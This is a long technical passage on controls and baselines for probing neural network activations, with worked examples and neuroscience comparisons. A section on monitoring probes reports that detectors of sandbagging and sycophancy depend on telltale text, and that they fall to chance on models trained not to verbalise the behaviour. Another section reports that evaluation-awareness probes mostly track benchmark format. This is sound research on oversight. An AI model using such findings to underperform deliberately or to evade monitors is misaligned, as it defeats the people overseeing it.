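Shuffling the labels across all examples and rerunning the entire analysis tests the procedure more than the probe. The held-out score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the researcher may have used the test data to choose the layer or used test labels in the preprocessing.

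A shuffled-label control doesn't reveal that a probe is very flexible, because even a very flexible probe scores at chance on test labels that follow no rule it could learn from the training data. The control also misses near-duplicates across the training and test sets, since shuffling usually gives them different labels. Holding out whole groups of related examples is a better check for duplicates.

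*Represented but misread* (2026) took both precautions when probing language models for information about a text's authorship. It held out whole groups of texts from the same source and shuffled labels only within groups. This shuffle preserves differences between sources in how common each label is, so a control score above chance would show that the probe can raise its score by recognising the source.

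### An untrained copy of the network

The random-initialisation baseline applies the same probe to the same architecture before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted sentiment with more than trivial accuracy from a BERT model with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the emotions pictured.

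The paper recommends testing a trained network's result against those of many random copies. With $B$ copies, of which $k$ score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies with random weights are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores as high as the trained network. The size of the gap matters too, because even a tiny improvement can be statistically reliable.

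The same paper suggests other comparisons, such as partly trained checkpoints, networks with one block of weights reset, and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are a good control for claims about single neurons, but they can't test an L2-penalised linear probe on the whole layer because they don't change its score.

An "untrained" baseline can still contain trained parts. Hewitt and Liang's kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context to them, so the comparison tested what training had added to the processing of context. A linear probe reached 96.3% on this baseline, against 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers.

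When the probe had a hidden layer, its accuracy was 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on the second trained layer. Linear selectivity was 31.4 for that trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the untrained network's probe relied more on recognising words. A wide random layer can keep so much of its input that a probe can decode almost anything from it. We therefore can't tell much from similar accuracies about how the two networks arrange the information, and we shouldn't conclude that the trained layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

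### The input as a baseline

A probe on the raw input shows how much of the score requires no network. For text, this input is usually a bag of words, often with TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that appear in few documents. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained the same kind of classifier as its probe, on the same data splits, using four descriptions of the text: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and length alone. It used the strongest of these, the character sequences, as the baseline, whereas a weaker one would have made the network look better.

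In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) compared linear probes with both guessing and word counts. They gave 4,000 short descriptions of situations to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the probes to identify which of ten emotions each one described.

| Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| guessing | 10.0% |
| word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| linear probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

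The probe scores more than 50 points above guessing, but word counts alone achieve 83% of that gain. The remaining nine points amount to 72 more correct answers on the 800 test descriptions, which is too many to dismiss as chance. Layer 11 does make emotion easier to read, but by much less than the gain over guessing.

Subtracting the two scores can still understate what the layer adds, because the probe and the word-count baseline may be right on different examples. A better comparison is to train one probe on both the word counts and the activations, and measure how much it improves on a probe trained on the word counts alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues call this "conditional probing."

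An input baseline covers only the properties that someone thought to include. A bag of words, for instance, omits word order. Order matters a great deal for structural probes, which measure grammatical distance between words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested these probes on sentences in which adverbs separated the subject from its verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs don't change the grammatical link, but a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes evidently relied in part on words being close together.

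A further control used distances between the raw activations, without a trained probe. These distances did as well as the probes for the innermost subject and verb in nested sentences, where the two words are adjacent. But on syntactic links overall, the probes were far more accurate than either the raw activations or a baseline using word position. Proximity explains only part of the structural probes' success.

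### Counting the effort

Probes on two layers can reach the same final accuracy even if one needs far more training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difference by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree in advance on a probe, its random seed and its training procedure. In the "online" version of the code:

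1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without using a probe. With $K$ categories, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels. Their probes are identical because they use the same seed and procedure.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

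With $M$ blocks, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, and $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the activation vector and label of example $j$. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. The researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its log-loss on each new block. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later training set was about twice the size of the one before.

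Here is an invented example with 1,600 yes-or-no labels and two layers. By the last block, the probes on both layers are equally good.

| Labels | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| total | 410 bits | 720 bits |

Layer B's labels take 310 more bits to encode because its probe took longer to learn the rule. Without a probe, either set of labels would take 1,600 bits.

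Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The codelength was still shorter for the real tags, because the probe needed many more examples to memorise the random ones. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter codelength for the real tags.

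The gap between trained and untrained networks was also wider in codelength than in accuracy. On a larger tagging dataset, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% with training and 95.7% without, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. A second, "variational" code, which directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights, gave similar results except on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the second layer's variational codelength was slightly shorter without training (54.3 kilobits) than with it (56.8), while its online codelength was shorter with training (55 kilobits) than without it (65).

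The online code resembles explicitness, which measures how a probe's loss falls as the probe becomes more flexible, but the online code varies the number of examples instead. Its result depends on the type of probe, the training procedure and the block sizes, so codelengths are comparable only when these are all the same. A short code shows only that the rule was easy to find. For example, the code will be very short if exclamation marks predict the sentiment of every review.

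### Whether the most accurate probe is the right one

Pimentel and colleagues object to restraining probes. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, so they always prefer the most accurate probe. A layer cannot contain more information about a feature than its input does, and if different inputs always produce different activations, the layer contains exactly as much. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a probe "found" the feature or "learned the task", because it could not have learned the task from activations that lacked the information.

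They also criticise the control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Such a table isn't ideal for real tagging, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. And since learning a language involves memorising words, they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising.

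Their alternative is a control function, which strips some information from the activations, for example everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the amount of information lost:

$$G = I(Y;Z) - I(Y;c(Z)).$$

In theory $G$ can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, training 50 neural networks for each estimate and keeping the best. For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText word vectors in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the one on fastText left 0.23.

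BERT's activations determine the word, so they can't contain less information than the word's fixed vector. The experiment was designed to measure how much information was present, but the probe couldn't extract all of it from the available examples. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. In a follow-up cited in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and different colleagues proposed trading off a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

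The two sides are answering different questions. The most accurate probe is best for measuring what anyone could learn from the activations, given enough data and computation. For example, someone checking whether stored activations could expose patients' names should use the best probe available, because an attacker would do the same. But a perfect probe's score would depend only on the inputs and labels, so it would be the same for any network that maps different inputs to different activations. A restricted probe or a codelength is more informative for claims about what training has achieved or which layer makes a feature accessible, because those claims concern how easily information can be extracted.

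### When a score is zero by construction

Some researchers try to rule out a shortcut by subtracting it from the activations before probing. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, did this with networks that predict the properties of molecules, to test whether their layers encode a molecule's geometry in addition to its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions). Steier used least squares to predict each unit's activation from six numbers describing the composition, and kept the residual, the part the prediction missed.

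To check the residuals, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from them. Average atomic mass depends only on composition, so success would show that the residuals still contained some information about composition. Ridge regression gave an R² of about zero for all six models in the comparison. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, gave 0.68 to 0.95. Steier describes the tree scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals.

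However, average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions that Steier had just subtracted, so the linear probe was bound to score about zero whatever the network encoded. The trees found real information because, as Steier explains, least squares removes only the linear part and leaves nonlinear functions of composition in place.

An example with three molecules shows this. Let $c$, the number of oxygen atoms, be 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let one unit's activation equal $c^2$. The best straight-line prediction of that activation from $c$ leaves residuals of 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. These have zero correlation with $c$, so a linear probe fails to recover $c$ from them. But each value of $c$ has a different residual, so a decision tree recovers $c$ perfectly. It would therefore be misleading to treat the tree's score as evidence about geometry, or the linear probe's score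 as evidence that the residuals no longer encode composition.

The same arithmetic weakens the main result of Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 750 problems from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they subtracted everything linearly predictable from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format.

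But each benchmark supplied only one type of reasoning, so subtracting the benchmark's identity also subtracted the type of reasoning. The score would have collapsed even if the model had encoded the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues are right that their 100% score isn't evidence of separate reasoning types, because "deductive" and "from the first benchmark" applied to the same examples. Their permutation test, with a p-value below 0.0002, couldn't detect this overlap.

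The remedy is to vary the two properties independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* did this for probes that supposedly detect whether a language model recognises it is being tested. Its prompts paired test and non-test contexts with both structured and free-form layouts. The probes mostly responded to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

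### Text that gives the answer away

Such confounds matter for probes that monitor language models for harmful behaviour, because the text being processed often mentions the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The textual evidence could be an instruction in the system prompt or a remark in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

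The study also compared ordinary, unfiltered evaluations with specially trained models, known as model organisms, whose outputs never put the behaviour into words.

| Behaviour | AUROC, unfiltered evaluation | AUROC, models trained not to verbalise |
|---|---|---|
| sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the second score is almost exactly chance. The two scores in each pair come from different networks as well as different text. The extra training may have altered how the activations encode the behaviour, so the drop can't be attributed to missing words alone. The drop is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to use such a monitor to catch a model whose text doesn't mention what it is doing.

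*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes clearly depended on those words. The study treats this as a collapse, but a readout with no information would score about 0.5. Reversing the probe's answers would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the edited prompts still differed systematically in a way the probe picked up. Refitting the probe on edited prompts, with a word-count baseline alongside, would help show whether the editing introduced a new cue.

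### Features with a known answer

All these controls leave some doubt about real networks, because nobody knows the correct score. One way round this is to plant a feature. Take real activations $h$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, draw a random value $s$ for each example with mean 0 and variance 1, and add it along a chosen direction $v$:

$$h' = h + \beta s v.$$

Because $s$ is independent of everything else, the best possible linear probe has a known score:

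$$R^2 = \frac{\beta^2 q}{1 + \beta^2 q}, \qquad q = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{q}$, the correct score is 0.5. If the researcher's procedure returns 0.2, it is losing signal because of too few examples, a poorly chosen penalty or some preprocessing step. With $\beta = 0$, the test score should be about zero, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak. Estimating $\Sigma$ for a wide layer takes many examples, but they don't need labels.

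Planting features in different ways can test other readouts. A feature planted along a neuron's axis should be easy to find in that neuron, while one planted along a random direction should require a probe on the whole layer. If two planted features each take the value +1 or −1, a linear probe should score zero on their product.

A planted signal can also pass through part of the network before the probe reads it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected a signal at layer 0 of the language model OLMo 3 32B and trained a nine-way probe to identify the injected sentence from layer 24. In one experiment, the training and test sentences came from separate pools, so the probe could not succeed by memorising the training sentences. The researchers also recorded the model's own answer to the same question, which makes it possible to compare what a probe can read with what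 the model reports.

In other cases, researchers know the whole computation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench then trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation with more realistic weights. For that paper, researchers applied this training to 30 candidate programs and kept the eight networks that passed their check. These networks are mainly meant for testing methods that locate circuits, but they are also suitable for testing probes because the program specifies which variables the network computes.

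A probe may still recover a variable that the program never computes, since the input may determine it. The variable is then accessible, but it would be wrong to infer from the score that the program computes it. Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee that a probe will be reliable on a large language model, whose features may be less tidy than planted ones.

The right answer is sometimes known for real data too. Steier compared pairs of molecules with the same chemical formula but different structures, and used a linear classifier to predict which of the two had the larger energy gap between two particular electron orbitals. Composition is identical within each pair, so it can't help. Using the composition part of the activations, the classifier scored 52.5% for every model, close to chance. Using the residuals, it scored between 66.5% and 94.6%. This is better evidence that the residuals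 contain structural information than a zero that the subtraction guaranteed.

### Symptoms, causes and controls

| Symptom | Likely error | Likely causes | Control that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best neuron scores low and a linear probe scores high | understatement | a distributed code, or a poor choice of neuron | plot the score against the number of neurons, for the original and randomly rotated axes |
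| The training score is high and the test score is low | understatement | too few examples, or too weak a penalty | add examples and search a wider range of penalties |
| Correlation or AUROC is high and R² is low | understatement | too strong a penalty, or interference between rare features | weaken the penalty; if R² stays low, test new combinations of features |
| A linear probe scores low and a nonlinear probe scores high | either | a badly chosen label, a nonlinear code, superposition, or a probe that computes the feature itself | relabel the feature, add outputs to the linear probe, probe the next layer, and give both probes a control task |
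| Every probe scores low | understatement, or none | the wrong layer or token, a faulty procedure, or no accessible feature | try other locations, then plant a feature of known strength |
| The score stays above guessing with shuffled labels | overstatement | choices made on the test data, or preprocessing that used test labels | make every choice within the training data and repeat the shuffle |
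| The score falls when whole groups are held out | overstatement | near-duplicates, or recognition of the source | balance the labels within each source and remove duplicates |
| The control-task score is also high | overstatement | a probe that memorises, or activations that identify words clearly | test on new words and compare codelengths |
| An untrained network scores as well | overstatement | information passed on from the input, or a test too easy to show what training added | compare learning curves, codelengths and an input baseline |
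| Word counts or text length score as well | overstatement | a cue in the wording | match the wording across labels and refit |
| The score falls when the format changes | overstatement | a format that matches the label in the training data | combine every format with every label, then retrain |
| The AUROC falls far below 0.5 after an edit | either | a reversed cue, or a new cue from the edit | refit on edited inputs and compare with word counts |
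| A linear probe scores zero after linear removal and trees score high | either | a zero guaranteed by the removal, or nonlinear traces of the removed property | compare examples that match on the removed property |

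## Separating the arrangement of information from the capacity to hold it

Even when a probe score passes every control, it may not show whether a layer holds a lot of information or arranges it conveniently. The table lists how four operations affect a layer, assuming the readout receives the activations without noise.

| Operation | Single-unit readouts | Distances | Best linear probe, no penalty | Information |
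|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation | change | same | same | same |
| invertible linear stretch | change, unless it runs along the units' axes | change | same | same |
| invertible nonlinear map | can change | can change | can change | same |
| projection onto fewer dimensions | can change | same or smaller | same or worse | same or less |

Stretching one direction tenfold raises the variance along it a hundredfold. As with rescaled units, an unpenalised probe can compensate by adjusting its weights, but a penalised probe cannot do so freely.

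A nonlinear map can change which features a linear probe can decode. Suppose two units carry $s_1$ and $s_2$, each +1 or −1, and the map replaces the second unit's activation with the product $s_1 s_2$. Multiplying the two new activations gives back $s_2$, so no information is lost. But a linear probe can no longer decode $s_2$, and it can now decode the product, which it couldn't before.

### What noise changes

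The information column is correct only if the readout receives the exact activations. Rounding, measurement error or randomness inside the network can add noise. If the noise is already in the activations, an invertible operation loses no information, because it transforms the signal and noise together.

An operation that shrinks a direction can make a feature harder to recover if noise enters afterward. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 along one direction, and the later noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without shrinking, a threshold at zero is practically always right. If the operation first shrinks that direction to a tenth of its length, the threshold is right only 84% of the time.

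A rotation is safe from later noise if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Under that condition, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain, the distances between activation vectors determine how well a readout can tell any stimuli apart. When the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, Kriegeskorte and Wei use the Mahalanobis distance between the average responses $f_i$ and $f_j$ to two stimuli:

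$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{(f_i - f_j)^\top \Sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-1} (f_i - f_j)}.$$

This measures distance in units of the noise, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma_{\text{noise}}$.

When responses are noisy, their arrangement also affects how much information they carry. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons whose average responses to 30 stimuli lay along a line. They bent the line and then folded it back on itself, keeping its length fixed. Neighbouring stimuli stayed equally easy to tell apart, but the mutual information fell because noise made stimuli on opposite sides of the fold easy to confuse. Without noise, all three shapes would have carried the same information.

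### Three meanings of capacity

A layer's capacity can be measured as a number of bits, a number of groupings or a number of categories per unit. The same layer can score high on one measure and low on another.

Capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of activation patterns a readout can distinguish. A layer of 768 units stored as 16-bit numbers can hold up to 12,288 bits, far more than the labels in a typical probing study require. Knowing this limit therefore does little to predict what a linear probe can do.

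Shattering dimensionality counts the ways a linear readout can separate a set of conditions into two groups. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines it this way but reports a linear decoder's accuracy averaged over all balanced groupings, which put half the conditions on each side. Four conditions have three balanced groupings, and eight have 35.

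How many are separable depends on the arrangement. Suppose the conditions are all the combinations of a few yes-or-no features, and each feature has its own direction in the layer, perpendicular to the others.

| Features | Conditions | Balanced groupings | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,435 | 52 |

If a layer gives each of three binary features its own direction, a linear readout can separate seven of the ways to divide the eight conditions into two equal groups. Three of these are the features themselves, and the other four are majority votes, such as "at least two of the three are present". This arrangement makes every named feature easy to read, but almost every other grouping impossible to read linearly. Four features produce 16 conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 6,435 ways. If the layer instead scattered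 those conditions at random over 15 or more dimensions, a linear readout could separate all 6,435 groupings.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens when the points outnumber the dimensions. For $P$ points without special alignments in $N$ dimensions, a linear readout without a threshold can separate

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

of the $2^P$ possible labellings. At $P = 2N$ this is exactly half of them, and in a large layer the change is abrupt. With 768 units and 1,400 random points, more than 99.9% of labellings are separable. With 1,700 points, fewer than one in 10,000 are. The limit is therefore two random points per dimension, which also means that a linear probe can fit random labels perfectly when it has almost twice as many training examples as units.

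Categories usually cover more than one point. Pictures of the same dog from different angles produce a surface of activation vectors, called a manifold. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) extended Cover's limit from points to manifolds. Manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per unit that a linear readout can separate with high probability when each manifold has a random label shared by all its points.

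*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) gives a short derivation for the worst case, in which each manifold extends without limit in $D$ directions. The probe's weights must be perpendicular to all of those directions, because otherwise moving along a manifold would eventually cross the boundary. With $P$ manifolds, this uses up $PD$ dimensions and reduces each manifold to a single point in the remaining $N - PD$. Cover's limit then gives $P = 2(N - PD)$, or

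$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

A layer with 4,096 units could separate about 8,192 points but only about 390 ten-dimensional manifolds of unlimited size. For manifolds of finite size, the number falls between these limits. If the manifolds have many dimensions, the theory predicts this number from their effective radius and effective dimension.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) interprets manifold capacity as the amount of linearly decodable object information per neuron. This interpretation applies to information about which object is present. A layer can raise its capacity for objects by shrinking each manifold, but when there is noise, shrinking makes differences within a manifold, such as a dog's pose, harder to read. Manifold capacity also differs from the number of features that fit in superposition, which depends on how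 many features are active at once.

### Measuring the arrangement

The most complete description of a layer's geometry is its distance matrix, which lists the distance between the activation vectors for each pair of stimuli. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the activations leaves the matrix unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare a network with a brain, or two layers with different numbers of units.

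Kriegeskorte and Wei use neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge to illustrate what the distances between activation vectors capture. If each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, the vectors for edges 30 degrees apart can be as far from each other as the vectors for edges 90 degrees apart. If each neuron responds to a wide range, the vectors lie close to a circle, and those for edges 30 degrees apart are much closer together than those for edges 90 degrees apart. Without noise, the activity of either population determines the orientation exactly.

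Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, point out that moving the representations of two stimuli further apart has no benefit once a readout can distinguish them perfectly. They therefore propose setting distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, with a linear increase in between. This removes differences among large distances and also among very small ones, which may be mostly noise.

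Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses a comparison of two layers into one number. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain their activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if every unit in one layer is uncorrelated with every unit in the other. Stretching one direction more than another changes it.

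The participation ratio describes a single layer. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along its principal components, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 if one component has nearly all of it.

Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a feature keeps the same direction in different contexts. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with red and blue triangles and circles. A researcher trains a linear decoder to tell triangles from circles using only the red stimuli, then tests it on the blue ones. An ordinary held-out test would include both colours in training, so the decoder could score perfectly even if shape had a different direction for each colour.

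### One layer in five arrangements

A layer with three units can separate all these measures. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$h = (s_1,\; s_2,\; c\,s_1 s_2).$$

The first two units identify the condition, so without noise the layer holds 2 bits for every value of $c$. At $c = 0$, the four points form a square, and a linear readout can separate two of the three balanced groupings, $s_1$ and $s_2$, but not the XOR feature, which is whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree. At any $c$ above 0, the third unit carries the XOR feature, so a linear readout can separate all three groupings.

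Now train a probe for $s_1$ using only the conditions where $s_2 = +1$. The two training points are $(1, 1, c)$ and $(-1, 1, -c)$, so the best direction is $w = (1, 0, c)$, with a threshold at zero. The probe's outputs are

$$w\cdot h = s_1(1 + c^2)\ \text{ where } s_2 = +1, \qquad w \cdot h = s_1(1 - c^2)\ \text{ where } s_2 = -1.$$

In training, the third unit was another copy of $s_1$. In the new conditions, it has the opposite sign and counteracts the first unit. The margin shrinks with $1 - c^2$ and reaches zero at $c = 1$, where the probe is at chance.

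The accuracies below are for a layer with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each unit, and they assume unlimited training data. The participation ratio and CKA are for the layer without noise.

| $c$ | Probe for agreement | Probe for $s_1$, all conditions | Probe for $s_1$, new conditions | Participation ratio | CKA with $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.00 | 1 |
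| 0.1 | 57.9% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.02 | 0.99998 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 91.0% | 2.45 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 3.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 0.4% | 2.00 | 0.33 |

An ordinary probe for $s_1$ gives the same score in every row, so it cannot reveal the change in arrangement. At $c = 1$, all four points are equally far apart, so the distances cannot be used to tell the three groupings apart or to identify $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the features from which the layer was built. At $c = 2$, the probe is almost always wrong in the new conditions, because the third unit outweighs the first.

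The participation ratio is 2 at both $c = 0$ and $c = 2$, although the two layers differ both in what a linear readout can separate and in how it generalises. CKA barely changes between $c = 0$ and $c = 0.1$ because the third unit has so little variance. Without noise, however, that step lets a linear readout decode a new feature perfectly. With noise, accuracy rises by only eight points, so here a count of separable groupings overstates the change and CKA understates it.

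Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 1 stretches the activations linearly, so it cannot change what an unpenalised probe trained on all conditions can decode from the noise-free activations. It does change how well a probe trained on some conditions works on the others. Cross-condition generalisation therefore measures geometry, and the score can be low even when the information is perfectly linearly accessible.

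### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables. The selectivity is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables. Rotating the first two units in the example would give them linear mixed selectivity, but it wouldn't make any new grouping separable. The third unit adds the extra grouping because its selectivity is nonlinear.

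Mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued that mixed selectivity is useful because varied nonlinear responses let downstream neurons compute many more functions of the same activity. In their recordings from monkeys, the activity had fewer dimensions on trials when the animals made mistakes.

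But high dimensionality has a drawback, as the $c = 1$ row shows. Bernardi and colleagues looked for both properties in monkeys that had learned to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed for all four images, without a signal. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, gave eight conditions and 35 balanced groupings. They recorded from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

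Around the time each new image appeared, before the neurons had responded to it, a linear decoder could read most of the 35 groupings of the previous trial's conditions. Its average accuracy was 70% to 75%, depending on the area. Very few groupings generalised to conditions left out of the training data. Context and reward generalised in all three areas. The monkey's action generalised in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where the decoder could still read it.

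The contrast is clearest for context. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the response to the image, ordinary decoding accuracy was about 90% and cross-condition accuracy was about 80%. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was again about 90%, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance. The usual held-out score alone would have shown no difference between the two cases.

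Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the brain used a perfectly tidy arrangement by simulating eight conditions at the corners of a box, with its sides adjusted to match the measured generalisation. In each brain area, the recorded activity allowed more accurate decoding across the 35 groupings than any of the 100 simulations. This resembles an intermediate value of $c$, where the distortion is large enough to make extra groupings readable but too small to ruin generalisation.

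They also linked the arrangement to behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition accuracy for context fell by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about seven in each prefrontal area, and all three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by five to seven points, nearly as much as cross-condition accuracy in the prefrontal areas, but its margin of error was much larger and the change was not significant. The data therefore support a link between the arrangement and behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary decoding accuracy is unrelated to behaviour.

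The arrangement can develop through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* measured how strongly individual neurons distinguished two contexts in each of two stimulus sets. Across neurons, the correlation between these measurements was −0.15 early in learning, which was not significant, and 0.37 by the end. By then, a decoder trained on one set also worked on the other.

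Bernardi and colleagues found the same separation in a small artificial network. They trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8, with one output for odd or even and another for whether the digit was above 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder could read all 35 balanced groupings of the digits with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two groupings from the training task generalised significantly across digits. Training rewarded only those two, so a readable grouping is weak evidence that the network learned it as a feature.

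### XORs in language models

Language models can make similarly arbitrary combinations readable. In one informal experiment, a researcher gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes on the 14th layer could read the XOR of these two features, which is true when a statement has either "Alice:" or "not" without the other. The model has no obvious use for this combination.

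The probes also succeeded on random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every case the researcher tried on this model. Another researcher, using a different model and product reviews labelled by sentiment, reached over 90% on each property alone but no more than 75% on the XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% without a separate direction for the XOR, so the finding may not apply to all models or features.

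The XOR might be readable because a large network applies so many nonlinear functions that some direction will match it by accident. To test this, the researcher shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still read the individual words, but the XOR score no longer exceeded 75%. This suggests that training matters. However, in a simulation with small random networks, XORs did become readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, so redundancy in a language model might account for some of the effect.

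Another possibility is that the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both compete for the same attention head. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, the activations would be

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + ab\,\delta,$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions and $\delta$ is the small change when both are present. Since the XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$, a linear probe can read it whenever $\delta$ points outside the plane of $v_a$ and $v_b$. Any consistent interaction is enough, however small.

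The researcher thought the most likely explanation was that the model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with the combination, and that the probe adds them up. A more speculative idea is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use any of them. Some combinations are clearly useful, such as combining a statement with "not", which reverses whether it is true. None of these explanations has decisive evidence, and more than one could be right.

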